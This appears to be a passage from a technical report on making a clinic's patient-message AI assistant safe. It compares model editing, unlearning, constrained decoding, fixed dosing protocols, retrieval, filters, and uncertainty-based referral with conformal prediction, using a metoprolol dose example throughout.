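The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the layer's desired and current outputs. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys this layer usually receives, and multiplying by its inverse keeps the change away from directions that many keys share. The formula guarantees that Ŵk\* equals v\*.

In two dimensions, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W leaves every key unchanged. The editor wants the key (1, 0) to give (1, 1). The difference Λ is (0, 1), and the new matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), sends (1, 0) to (1, 1). An unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8), used to give (0.6, 0.8) and now gives (0.6, 1.4). The second entry has risen by 0.6, which is the overlap (dot product) between this key and the edited one. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with the edited key, so it still gives (0, 1).

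Side effects therefore grow with the overlap between keys. Atenolol, a similar heart drug with its own dose limit, presumably has a key that overlaps more with metoprolol's than the Space Needle's key does. Editing what the model stores about one drug could change the dose it gives for the other.

Later editing methods try to limit the side effects of an edit. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. AlphaEdit allows only changes that don't affect the outputs for a set of protected keys. If the example protects (0.6, 0.8), the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.25). The edit still works and the protected key still gives (0.6, 0.8), but the unprotected key (0, 1) now gives (0, 0.25). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for harmless changes, but successive edits can use up that room.

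### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing where GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, stores a fact barely helps predict whether an edit there will succeed. ROME's inventors had first located where the model stores facts and then edited there, which seemed to show that inspection helps with editing. For each of 652 facts, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

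These figures need careful interpretation because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Still, the result held for other editing methods, measures and models. Oddly, it implies that an editor can override a fact almost anywhere, including in layers where tracing does not detect it. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which can indicate a good range of layers without showing where any one fact is. The steering experiments suggested the same.

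### Success in the test and success in use

In their own tests on GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues inserted false facts and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. ROME succeeded on 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

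A model can assign one answer a higher probability than its rival and still write something else. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct models' wrong answers, then let the edited models answer freely. Average success on Llama 2 was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Two weak methods lowered that average, and ROME reached 58.5% on Llama 2 and 69.1% on Llama 3. If edits to dose limits succeeded at ROME's Llama 3 rate, about six in twenty would fail.

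Much of the drop came from two practices in the earlier tests. Testers fed the model the correct token after each step, so that one mistake could not lead to another, and they cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. On Llama 3, with the bare question as input, ROME's success was 95.4% when testers cut the answer off and 47.8% when the model ended it. Edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with repetition or errors. If the assistant wrote "200 mg" and then "twice a day" in a draft to Ruth, it would pass a test that stopped after "mg" while recommending double the new limit.

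### Medical benchmarks

*Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two early medical test sets, one of which uses deliberately false facts as targets. *MedMKEB* (2025) extends such tests to medical models that also take images, and it too reports limitations in existing editors.

*Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful figures for clinical use. It took questions from two medical exams that a model had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers. It then tested the model on the same questions, on new clinical scenarios that relied on the same knowledge, and on unrelated questions that the model had answered correctly before. The table gives results for four of the six methods on Llama 3.1 8B, after single edits based on one of the exams.

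| Method | Edited question correct | New scenario correct | Unrelated answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

The exam has four options per question, so if the edited models were choosing among them, MEMIT did barely better than guessing. The best result for any model and exam was 66%, from LoRA on Qwen 2.5 7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, average performance improved by 7.7% when the edit used a short explanation, which the model had written from a reference text, instead of the answer alone. These models are small, and the questions cover general medical knowledge, not dose limits. Meng and colleagues did not investigate numerical knowledge either, so there is little evidence on editing a number.

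### Ripple effects

A new dose limit changes other facts. If the daily maximum falls from 400 mg to 200 mg, Ruth may take at most four 50 mg tablets a day instead of eight, and an existing prescription for 150 mg twice a day is now too high. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cohen and colleagues, who found that most editing methods often failed to update related facts.

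In the key-value picture, this may be because ROME changes what the layer writes when it receives the key for "metoprolol", while a question about tablets may draw on information from another layer or token. Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement with Seattle first need separate edits. The clinic could try to list every consequence of a new guideline and edit each one, but it would probably miss some, and each further edit has its own side effects.

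### Damage from many edits

A clinic might change a dozen dose limits a year, and a hospital several hundred, so edits need to survive later ones. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10%. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly, because later edits destroyed earlier ones. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method reached 30% in the batch tests with 1,000 edits.

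AlphaEdit, which *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) counts among the current mainstream editors, held up better than MEMIT in the medical tests. After 100 edits with MEMIT, the two Llama models scored zero on arithmetic and general knowledge and wrote strings of punctuation. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic score fell only from 77.9% to 76.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B's arithmetic score rose slightly, but its accuracy on medical subjects in MMLU, a separate exam benchmark, fell by 28.3%, a loss that a clinic checking only general abilities would have missed.

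The ranking can also reverse. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to the same Qwen model. AlphaEdit reduced its MMLU score from 62.8% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the edits still passed the usual test. MEMIT left the score at 60.5%, perhaps because Anand applied it in batches of 100, but it ruined a Mistral model under the same settings. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Anand used less data than usual to estimate C. Even so, the view of Barez and colleagues that AlphaEdit and similar methods have "largely reduced side effects" needs further testing before it can be accepted.

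Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose a reason why small edits can do so much damage. They compare the change an edit causes along each direction in activation space with the normal variation there:

R = √n |c| / σ

Here c is the change, n is the number of sample inputs, and σ/√n is the typical size of the activations in that direction. Activations normally vary so little in some directions that even a tiny c makes R larger than 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest values of R after 1,000 MEMIT edits were in such directions. The formula does not show that those directions contain anything important, so it is better for explaining how damage could spread than for predicting which abilities will suffer.

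### Removing knowledge

Sometimes the clinic may want the model to lose information. Ruth might ask it to delete her messages after it has fine-tuned the assistant on them, or the supplier might want to remove instructions for making a poison. Methods for this go by the name of unlearning. A common one continues training with a loss such as

L = L_keep − λL_forget

which makes the unwanted text less likely while preserving performance on other text. The coefficient λ sets the balance.

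For dangerous knowledge, testers usually check that the model's answers on the subject fall to chance level and that its other scores stay about the same. For patient data, the natural standard is a model that never trained on the patient's messages. A tester can compare the model's loss on Ruth's messages with its loss on similar messages from outside the training set. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean the tester cannot tell from the loss which messages the model trained on. An unusually high loss on Ruth's messages would also be a failure, because it would show someone had tried to remove them.

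Good scores on these tests can be misleading. Barez and colleagues call conventional unlearning brittle because it often suppresses knowledge without eliminating it, and a little further training can bring the knowledge back. A stricter test fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. The same fine-tuning should also be run on a model that never had the knowledge, since enough training can teach it to almost any model. If the unlearned model learns much faster, the information was probably still in its weights.

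This matters even if nobody attacks the system, because the clinic might restore removed knowledge by accident when it next fine-tunes the assistant on ordinary messages. If Ruth's messages entered only through a LoRA adapter, the clinic has the safer option of deleting the adapter and training a new one without them, which leaves no trace of them in the weights.

PISCES, a method that Barez and colleagues describe, tries to remove a concept from a model's weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that represent the concept, looks for columns of the MLPs' second matrices that activate those features, and rebuilds the columns with the features set to negative values. Accuracy on the unwanted concept fell to near chance while the model kept its general abilities, and the method was more precise than the alternatives tested. But it could miss any part of the concept that the autoencoder's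 features do not cover.

Removing knowledge may also be the wrong aim for a medical assistant. An assistant that knew nothing about fatal overdoses could not give a suicidal patient dangerous details, but it might not recognise an emergency when a patient writes that he has taken thirty tablets, and so might fail to escalate it as required.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is nothing to unlearn. Barez and colleagues report an experiment on safety-focused pretraining in which models with 6.9 billion weights still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This resistance is much stronger evidence that the models lack the knowledge than a low score on a quiz.

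However, filtering requires control of the original training, which is expensive, so a clinic that buys a finished model cannot use this method. Filtering also works only for material that the developer recognised in advance, so it could not have removed the old metoprolol limit, which was correct when the model was trained. A model without dangerous knowledge can still acquire it during use, for example by retrieving documents from the internet.

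### Erasing concepts from image generators

Image generators raise similar problems when they reproduce a living artist's style, sexual images or a recognisable patient's scan. In a diffusion model, developers can fine-tune the network so that a prompt naming the unwanted concept has the same effect as a neutral prompt, or they can calculate a change to the matrices through which the prompt influences the image. The second approach resembles ROME, whose update developed from work by Bau and colleagues (2020) on rewriting an image generator. Testers check that the concept no longer appears and that the quality of related images has not dropped. As with text, a concept may disappear under its usual name but return when someone describes it differently or finds an unusual prompt that produces it.

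### Editing the weights or supplying the guideline

The clinic could instead put a sentence in the prompt: "The maximum dose of metoprolol is 200 mg a day." This needs only black-box access. Staff can see which limit is in force and correct it in a minute. They can also keep the sentence when the supplier replaces the model, whereas they would have to recalculate an edit for the new weights. The model can also use the sentence to work out consequences, such as the number of tablets, while it writes the draft.

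Ren and colleagues report that a simple retrieval system outperformed every weight-editing method in every condition they tested. This is the best direct comparison available, though it did not cover clinical doses.

Supplying text can also fail, because the software might retrieve nothing, or retrieve an old dose table along with the new one. Anand gave Qwen questions with one correct document, one outdated document and one designed to mislead. The model answered only 59.2% correctly before any editing, and 45.4% after 1,000 MEMIT edits to other facts. Few real prompts would contain so much conflict, but the result suggests that the clinic should keep a single current dose table and should not assume that edits will make the model better at using it.

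For the dose requirement, putting the limit in the prompt is the better first choice. This can be enough if the software reliably supplies a single, current limit for each drug in a message and tests on complete drafts show an acceptably low error rate. Editing may be worth trying if the model cannot receive documents or keeps repeating the old limit despite the prompt. The clinic would need to make only a few edits, then test the model on paraphrases, tablet counts, similar drugs and whole drafts.

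Both methods make the right dose more likely, but neither can guarantee that the assistant never states one outside the approved range. The model can still generate 500 mg unless something outside the model blocks it.

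## Restricting outputs with grammars, fixed protocols and filters

Constrained decoding is the strongest of four ways to restrict what the assistant writes. A program controls sampling and can make a forbidden string, such as "500 mg", impossible. A fixed protocol leaves the dose to ordinary code. Filters and retrieval from approved documents only make a bad draft less likely.

### Blocking tokens

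Constrained decoding acts after the model has given every token a probability and before the program draws one. The program checks whether the text so far, plus a candidate token, could still grow into a permitted string. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* describes the result as a mask, a list of ones and zeros that *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) uses to set the probability of every failing token to zero. The program then rescales the others so that they add up to one:

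p′(s) = p(s) / Z for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

Z is the total probability the model gave the allowed tokens. Suppose the approved single doses of metoprolol are 25, 50 and 100 mg, and the draft to Ruth has reached "Your dose is". The allowed tokens' probabilities add up to 0.75, so the program divides each probability by 0.75.

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
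| 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 500 | 25% | 0% |
| 100 | 15% | 20% |
| 25 | 10% | 13% |

*ChopChop* (2025) calls constrained decoding sound if every string it produces satisfies the rule. For the dose requirement, soundness matters more than a low error rate because it does not depend on the weights or on a sample of test messages. If the supplier replaced the model, the clinic would have to adapt the rule to the new tokeniser, but the guarantee would be the same.

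The mask guarantees only that the dose is within the approved range. Ruth takes 50 mg, so 100 mg would double her dose, yet the mask has raised the probability of 100 mg from 15% to 20%. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that structured output in general can have the required form and still be false. The rule also has to cover every way of stating a dose. "50 mg" passes the check, but the next sentence might tell Ruth to take ten tablets. The clinic would need a rule for the whole draft, such as fixed wording with one slot for the dose and no other numbers.

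Masking one token at a time can also distort the probabilities of the model's outputs. Suppose the model starts with "100" 60% of the time and with "50" 40% of the time, but adds another zero after "100" 95% of the time. Without a mask, it writes 1000 mg 57% of the time, 50 mg 40% and 100 mg 3%. The mask allows "100", because 100 mg is a permitted dose, and then blocks the extra zero. The model now writes 100 mg 60% of the time, and a nurse is less likely to catch this error because 100 mg is a believable dose, while 1000 mg is absurd.

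*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that avoid this by keeping the model's relative probabilities for whole strings. In this example, they would give 50 mg a probability of 93%. Exact sampling is impractical for large grammars, but a clinic with three permitted doses could have the model score all three.

### The dispute over answer quality

Researchers disagree about whether constraints make a model's answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested small models with at most 3 billion weights. Enforcing a format raised the share of validly formatted outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a second test, a model turned requests into calendar entries. Every entry was validly formatted with or without enforcement, but 91.5% were correct when the prompt merely asked for the format and 48.0%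 when a mask enforced it. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations. When asked for a 30-minute meeting, the model once booked 180 minutes, an entry that a calendar program would accept.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that most such losses come from comparing different prompts and formats. They prove that, if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the rule permits the correct answer Y, masking cannot make Y less likely:

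p′(Y) = p(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ p(Y)

There is one Z for each of the T tokens in Y, and none of them can exceed 1. The two metoprolol examples are consistent with this, since the probability of 50 mg rose from 50% to 67% in the first and stayed at 40% in the second. But the proof does not cover the harm done by the wrong answers that remain, and it fails if the right answer is missing from the list. If Ruth's doctor had prescribed 75 mg, the mask would force a wrong dose unless the list also included something like "a nurse will confirm your dose".

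In experiments with matched prompts on open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constraining the answer generally helped, with improvements of up to 17.4% from ruling out invalid answers. One of the tasks was to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint required exactly four letters, which gives away part of the answer. A clinic would gain less on tasks where it knows less about the answer in advance.

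Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately in six open-weight models. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average from the request alone. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on a maths test when a mask enforced XML, a markup format, so the clinic would have to test its own combination of model and format.

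Task difficulty also matters. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve hard maths problems inside a long form written in JSON, a common data format. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens, while the accuracy of the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. But Haiku was one of the three models that lost no accuracy in the tests by Lee and colleagues, which probably used less demanding forms. Fan requested the format in the prompt without a mask, so these results support the view that the format, rather than the mask, causes most of the loss in accuracy.

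The two sides largely agree on a remedy: letting the model reason in ordinary text and applying the constraint afterwards. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a free draft before the constrained answer raised a 1-billion-weight model's score on school maths from 15.24% to 39.0%. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a second call to reformat the answer nearly doubles the number of tokens, but switching to the constraint partway through a single reply added fewer than 15. Masking also takes time. *Pre³* (2025) measured a latency of 148 milliseconds with a mask and 92 without when a server handled 512 requests at once. The extra 56 milliseconds would hardly matter to one clinic.

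Constrained decoding does much less for the scope requirement, because no grammar defines what counts as a diagnosis. "That sounds like angina" and "your heart may be short of blood" both suggest one, but they share no word that the clinic could forbid. If the clinic permitted only a few dozen approved sentences, every draft would stay in scope, but the model could still choose the wrong sentence and tell Ruth only that her refill is on its way.

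### Leaving the decision to ordinary code

If the list of permitted doses came from Ruth's own prescription, it would contain only 50 mg, and the model would have no choice to make. The clinic could then have ordinary code set the dose. In a fixed protocol, the model talks with the patient and extracts values, and ordinary code determines what to do with them.

UpDoc, which adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, has this structure. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. According to the FDA (2025) clearance letter and attached summary, patients use voice, chat or a keypad to report their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and the insulin they have taken. A separate component computes the next dose "based solely on a treatment protocol" set by the prescriber, who enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule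 for adjustments. By default, a single adjustment cannot raise or lower the dose by more than 20%.

The software does not interpret symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol covers, the dose may change or the system may lock. If the protocol does not cover it, the system always locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

These limits restrict how much a mistake in the conversation can change the dose. Suppose a patient on 20 units reports a glucose level of 118 and the software records 180. Her next dose could rise to 24 units at most. Three such errors in a row could bring it to about 35 units, unless it reached the prescriber's maximum first. The limits would permit all of these doses, though any of them might be wrong for her.

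UpDoc's maker tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also sets conditions for certain future changes, such as adding a new insulin or a Spanish version. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, and the software must pass every test again. These conditions are close to the clinic's update requirement, which ordinary code can meet. Neither document gives an error rate for values that patients report by voice or chat, which a language model would handle.

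Sources disagree on whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance of what it calls the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models. In September, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device. The same article states that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way, although it quotes UpDoc's chief executive.

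The FDA has certainly cleared UpDoc, but its documents describe voice and chat without mentioning a language model, and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The evidence for a language model comes from the company's announcement and a patent. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the patent describes a language model that fills in values and a clinical algorithm that sets the dose. Both descriptions of UpDoc could be true if the FDA classifies the device by its cleared function and ignores a model that only collects data, but the public record does not show whether this is the case. UpDoc is therefore a precedent for separating data collection from dosing, but only weak evidence that the FDA has assessed a generative model.

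The message assistant could copy the structure. The model would extract "refill", "metoprolol" and "50 mg" from Ruth's message, and code would compare them with her prescription and write the line about the dose. If the record and the code were right, and no other part of the draft could mention a dose, the assistant would meet the dose requirement. It would also stay in scope, because the code could send only what somebody had programmed. But a protocol acts only on what the model extracts. If the model failed to extract the tightness in Ruth's chest, the code would receive an ordinary refill request, and a rule for unlisted symptoms would not apply.

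### Retrieval from approved documents

Retrieval leaves the model free to write but supplies text for it to rely on. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested it with a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer. Their program cut the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens. For each question it ranked the passages twice, once by similarity of meaning and once by shared words, and combined the two rankings:

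score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

A passage ranked first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or 0.032, about twice the score of a passage ranked first in one and missing from the other. Another model then re-sorted the top 20 passages, and the best five went into the prompt.

Five models answered 50 questions with and without these passages. An automated judge found invented or contradictory content in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% with it. Accuracy also improved, but the improvement was clear only in the weaker models. The retrieval step also made errors, with a recall of 92% for the five passages. Three surgeons who rated the answers were not supposed to know which ones had used the guideline, but they could tell 98.5% of the time. The automated judge may have responded to the same cues, so the improvement could be smaller than it appears. If the 4% rate carried over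 to the clinic, about 18 drafts a week would contain an unsupported claim.

Citations make unsupported claims easier to check but do not prevent them. Vollmer and colleagues used the retrieval logs to measure how well citations were grounded in the guideline, and the results ranged from 51% to 89%. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim, and describes earlier tests in which answers with valid links were not fully supported. For example, a draft could cite the clinic's current dose table for a number that the table doesn't contain.

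The choice of documents matters too. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* reports that when Microsoft's Copilot searched the open web to answer questions about dietary supplements, 72.7% of its 3,081 links led to unverified sources, mostly unregulated health websites.

Retrieval alone cannot exclude a wrong dose, and it might undermine the scope requirement. A guideline on chest pain, for example, would give the assistant better material for a diagnosis it is not supposed to make. Even if the clinic supplied only documents about refills and appointments, the model could still answer from what it learned in training.

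### Filters

A filter can block messages before they reach the model, or block the model's drafts before they reach the nurse. It needs only black-box access. A dose filter could be a few lines of code that find every number followed by "mg" and compare it with the approved range. This would always catch "500 mg" but miss "half a gram". A scope filter would have to be a trained classifier, with its own error rate.

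General-purpose classifiers can miss many harmful medical queries. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested several filters placed in front of language models on high-risk medical queries. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful queries, but almost none of the harmless ones. A filter can also make a reply worse by returning a standard refusal where the model might have written a more helpful one.

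*CLARITY* (2025), a system that directs patients to the right kind of care, has filters built for its purpose. The one for prohibited topics wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless messages. At 450 threads a week, that would mean at most seven wrongly blocked messages. The emergency detector had a false-positive rate of only 2% on 682 chats, a precision (the share of its flags that were right) of 0.72 and an F₁ score of 0.59. The F₁ score combines precision P and sensitivity S:

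F₁ = 2PS / (P + S)

Solving for S gives 0.50, so the detector missed about half the emergencies. Its developers had chosen the threshold to keep false alarms low, and they also gave every user a questionnaire about danger signs.

Misses are hard to count once a filter is running, because nobody looks at what it lets through. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations to check a mental-health chatbot. If such a review finds no missed cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on their share is about 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. At the Veterans Affairs rate of three urgent threads in 70, missing 0.5% of all threads would mean missing nearly 12% of the urgent ones.

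People can often get past a filter if they want to. For the dose requirement, a filter is still an easy second check on drafts where code has already supplied the doses. For the scope requirement, it may be the main restriction available on free text, and it will let some diagnoses through.

### The cost in generality

Tighter restrictions remove more of what makes a language model attractive. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, measured this trade-off at Amazon Pharmacy, where staff turn prescribers' notes into clear directions for patients. In their system, MEDIC, a small language model picks out the dose, frequency and other parts of the directions, and code assembles them into a sentence. Any of five rules can stop the process, for example if the frequency is missing or the directions conflict with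 a drug database.

The researchers compared MEDIC with a model they had fine-tuned on 1.5 million examples to write directions freely. Across 1,200 prescriptions, the unrestricted model made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC. But MEDIC produced directions for only about 80% of the prescriptions (the company rounded this figure to the nearest 20% for confidentiality), and on those the unrestricted model made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. MEDIC was safer overall because it stopped on difficult cases, while the other model wrote directions for them with unjustified confidence. When the pharmacy used MEDIC in its live system, the number of errors that pharmacists caught before they reached patients fell by 33%.

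The clinic would face the same trade-off with each restriction. With a grammar for single doses, the assistant could not write a plan to reduce metoprolol in steps, which is how doctors usually stop it. A refill protocol would include no reply to a patient who asks whether she can take her tablets with grapefruit juice. An assistant limited to approved documents would have to decline questions they don't cover. A scope filter strict enough to block every mention of the heart would also block draft advice for Ruth to get her chest checked.

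The clinic can restrict some parts of the draft more than others. Code could write the dose line from the prescription record, and the model could write the rest. A numerical check would then screen the model's text for any other dose, and a classifier would screen it for diagnoses. This would come close to guaranteeing that drafts meet the dose requirement, with a small loss of flexibility, but meeting the scope requirement would still depend on the classifier's error rate. A person would need to handle drafts that fail a check and messages that fit no protocol.

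## Abstaining and referring cases to a person

A failed dose check is a clear reason to pass a draft to a nurse. But some wrong drafts pass every check, and a program can hold these back only if something in the model's output or activations suggests an error. To abstain, which means declining to answer and passing the case to a person, the program needs a score that tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and a threshold above which it refers the case.

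### Signals of uncertainty

The score that needs the least extra computation comes from the token probabilities, which the model computes anyway. A program can average them over an answer and refer the case to a person if the average is low. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, show how this method can fail on medical terms. In their example, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which its tokeniser split into five tokens. The model was very unsure about the first token, "Ant", but gave the remaining tokens high probabilities. The average was 0.754, which is high for a wrong diagnosis. For example, a first token at 10% and four more at 91% would give about the same average.

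Another approach is to sample several answers to the same input and see whether they agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one answer count together, and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the assistant writes ten drafts to Ruth. Seven only confirm the refill, two ask her to phone the clinic about her chest, and one tells her to call 911. H is then 0.80, whereas ten drafts with the same meaning would give 0. The weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Ren, Zhan and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that has seen many more cases of flu may answer "flu" in nearly every sample. If the assistant treats almost every refill request as routine, its ten drafts to Ruth will agree too.

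The program can also ask the model how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100, or ask it several times whether its answer is true and count the yeses. With access to activations, researchers can train a probe to predict errors or semantic entropy. *Reverse Probing* (2026) describes a version for clinical summaries, in which a model explains each sentence ten times and a probe learns to predict how much the explanations vary. The trained probe needs no repeated sampling, but it would learn to give a low score to mistakes the model makes consistently.

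### How well the signals predict errors

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave ten open models 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties. Semantic entropy over ten answers to the same question was the best signal overall, and most scores based on a single answer did poorly. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest AUROC for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, although it answered only about half the obstetrics questions correctly. It was also among the worst calibrated, where good calibration means, for example, that 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration matters less than AUROC for referral because a clinic can choose the referral threshold from its own data, but it would matter if a nurse saw the confidence figure.

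Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as sampling one. For two models that write out their reasoning, Testoni and Calixto found a substitute that needs less computing. A simple regression on the length of the reasoning, the number of questions in it and the number of times "Wait" appeared performed almost as well as semantic entropy.

Unlike exam questions, patients' messages often lack some of the information needed to answer them. Ren, Zhan and colleagues therefore tested 27 methods on 583 cases, revealing the patient's information in six stages, and no method did well throughout. The table combines their results with those of other studies.

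| Signal | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Grey-box access and one answer | One version on Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.766 on exam cases and 0.501 on simulated patients |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers | Best overall for Testoni and Calixto |
| Stated confidence | One further question to the model | Beat token probabilities and sampling on two sets of consultations, but did poorly on exam cases |
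| Probe | Activations and labelled cases | AUROC of 0.814 for separating hazards that Qwen flagged from those it missed |

The figure for the probe is weak evidence because it comes from the triage experiment by Basu and colleagues, which had problems with scoring and testing. Stated confidence is also hard to rely on. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, stated confidence was near chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sampling did best in that study, but it took six to eleven times as much computation as a single answer.

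Ren, Zhan and colleagues argue that a confidence score should also reflect whether the patient has provided enough information. Their method, MedConf, retrieves the symptoms expected for a diagnosis and has the model mark each one as supported, missing or contradicted. On the simulated patients, its AUROC with Llama 3.1 was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods, though that average includes some very weak ones. The idea still suits the clinic. Ruth blames a cold but mentions no cough or fever, and she doesn't say whether the tightness goes away when she rests. A program that counted these gaps could refer her message even if all ten drafts agreed.

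### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the assistant gives each message a probability of being "urgent" and a probability of being "routine".

1. The clinic collects n messages that nurses have labelled and that nobody used to build the system. Here n is 999.
2. For each message, a program computes the score s = 1 − p(correct label). A score near 1 means that the assistant gave the correct label a low probability.
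3. The clinic chooses an error rate α, here 0.05. The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 1,000 × 0.95, so q is the 950th smallest of the 999 scores.
4. For a new message, the program computes 1 − p for both labels and keeps each label that scores q or less.
5. If exactly one label remains, the assistant acts on it. Otherwise a nurse gets the message.

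Suppose q is 0.80. If the assistant gives Ruth's message a 30% probability of being urgent, "urgent" scores 0.70 and "routine" scores 0.30. Both scores are below q, so both labels remain and a nurse reads the message. If the probability of "urgent" is 10%, that label scores 0.90, which is above q, so it drops out and the assistant treats the message as routine.

The guarantee is that

P(the program keeps the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

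provided that the new message comes from the same source as the calibration messages. In that case, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when the program ranks it among the other 999. In 950 of those places it is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which will simply keep both labels more often and refer more messages.

### What the guarantee leaves out

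The 95% is an average over all messages like the calibration messages, and it does not apply separately to those the assistant handles alone. Suppose both labels remain for 60% of messages. The correct label is always one of the two, so every error falls in the other 40% of messages, where the error rate could be 12.5% (5% ÷ 40%).

The guarantee also does not apply separately to emergencies. If 600 of 10,000 messages are emergencies, an error rate of 5% allows 500 errors, and all 500 could be emergencies labelled as routine. The assistant would then miss 83% of emergencies without violating the guarantee.

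The clinic can partly fix this by calibrating on emergencies alone. With 99 of them and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 99th smallest score, which is the largest. The program would then keep "urgent" for at least 99% of emergencies on average. But this is also an average over all the sets of 99 emergencies that the clinic might have collected, and with its own set the program could miss more than 1%. With 95% confidence, the clinic could say only that the program would miss less than about 3% of emergencies. To lower that bound to 1%, it would need about 300 emergencies, as many as for a direct test.

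The program can still do badly on smaller groups. Suppose it keeps the correct label for 97% of messages from patients writing in their first language and 77% of messages from other patients. If the second group sends 10% of messages, the average is exactly 95%. If the clinic then takes over a practice and the second group's share rises to 40%, the average falls to 89%. The procedure would not detect this drop, because new messages arrive without correct labels. A new model from the supplier would also invalidate the threshold, so the clinic would have to recalibrate under the update requirement.

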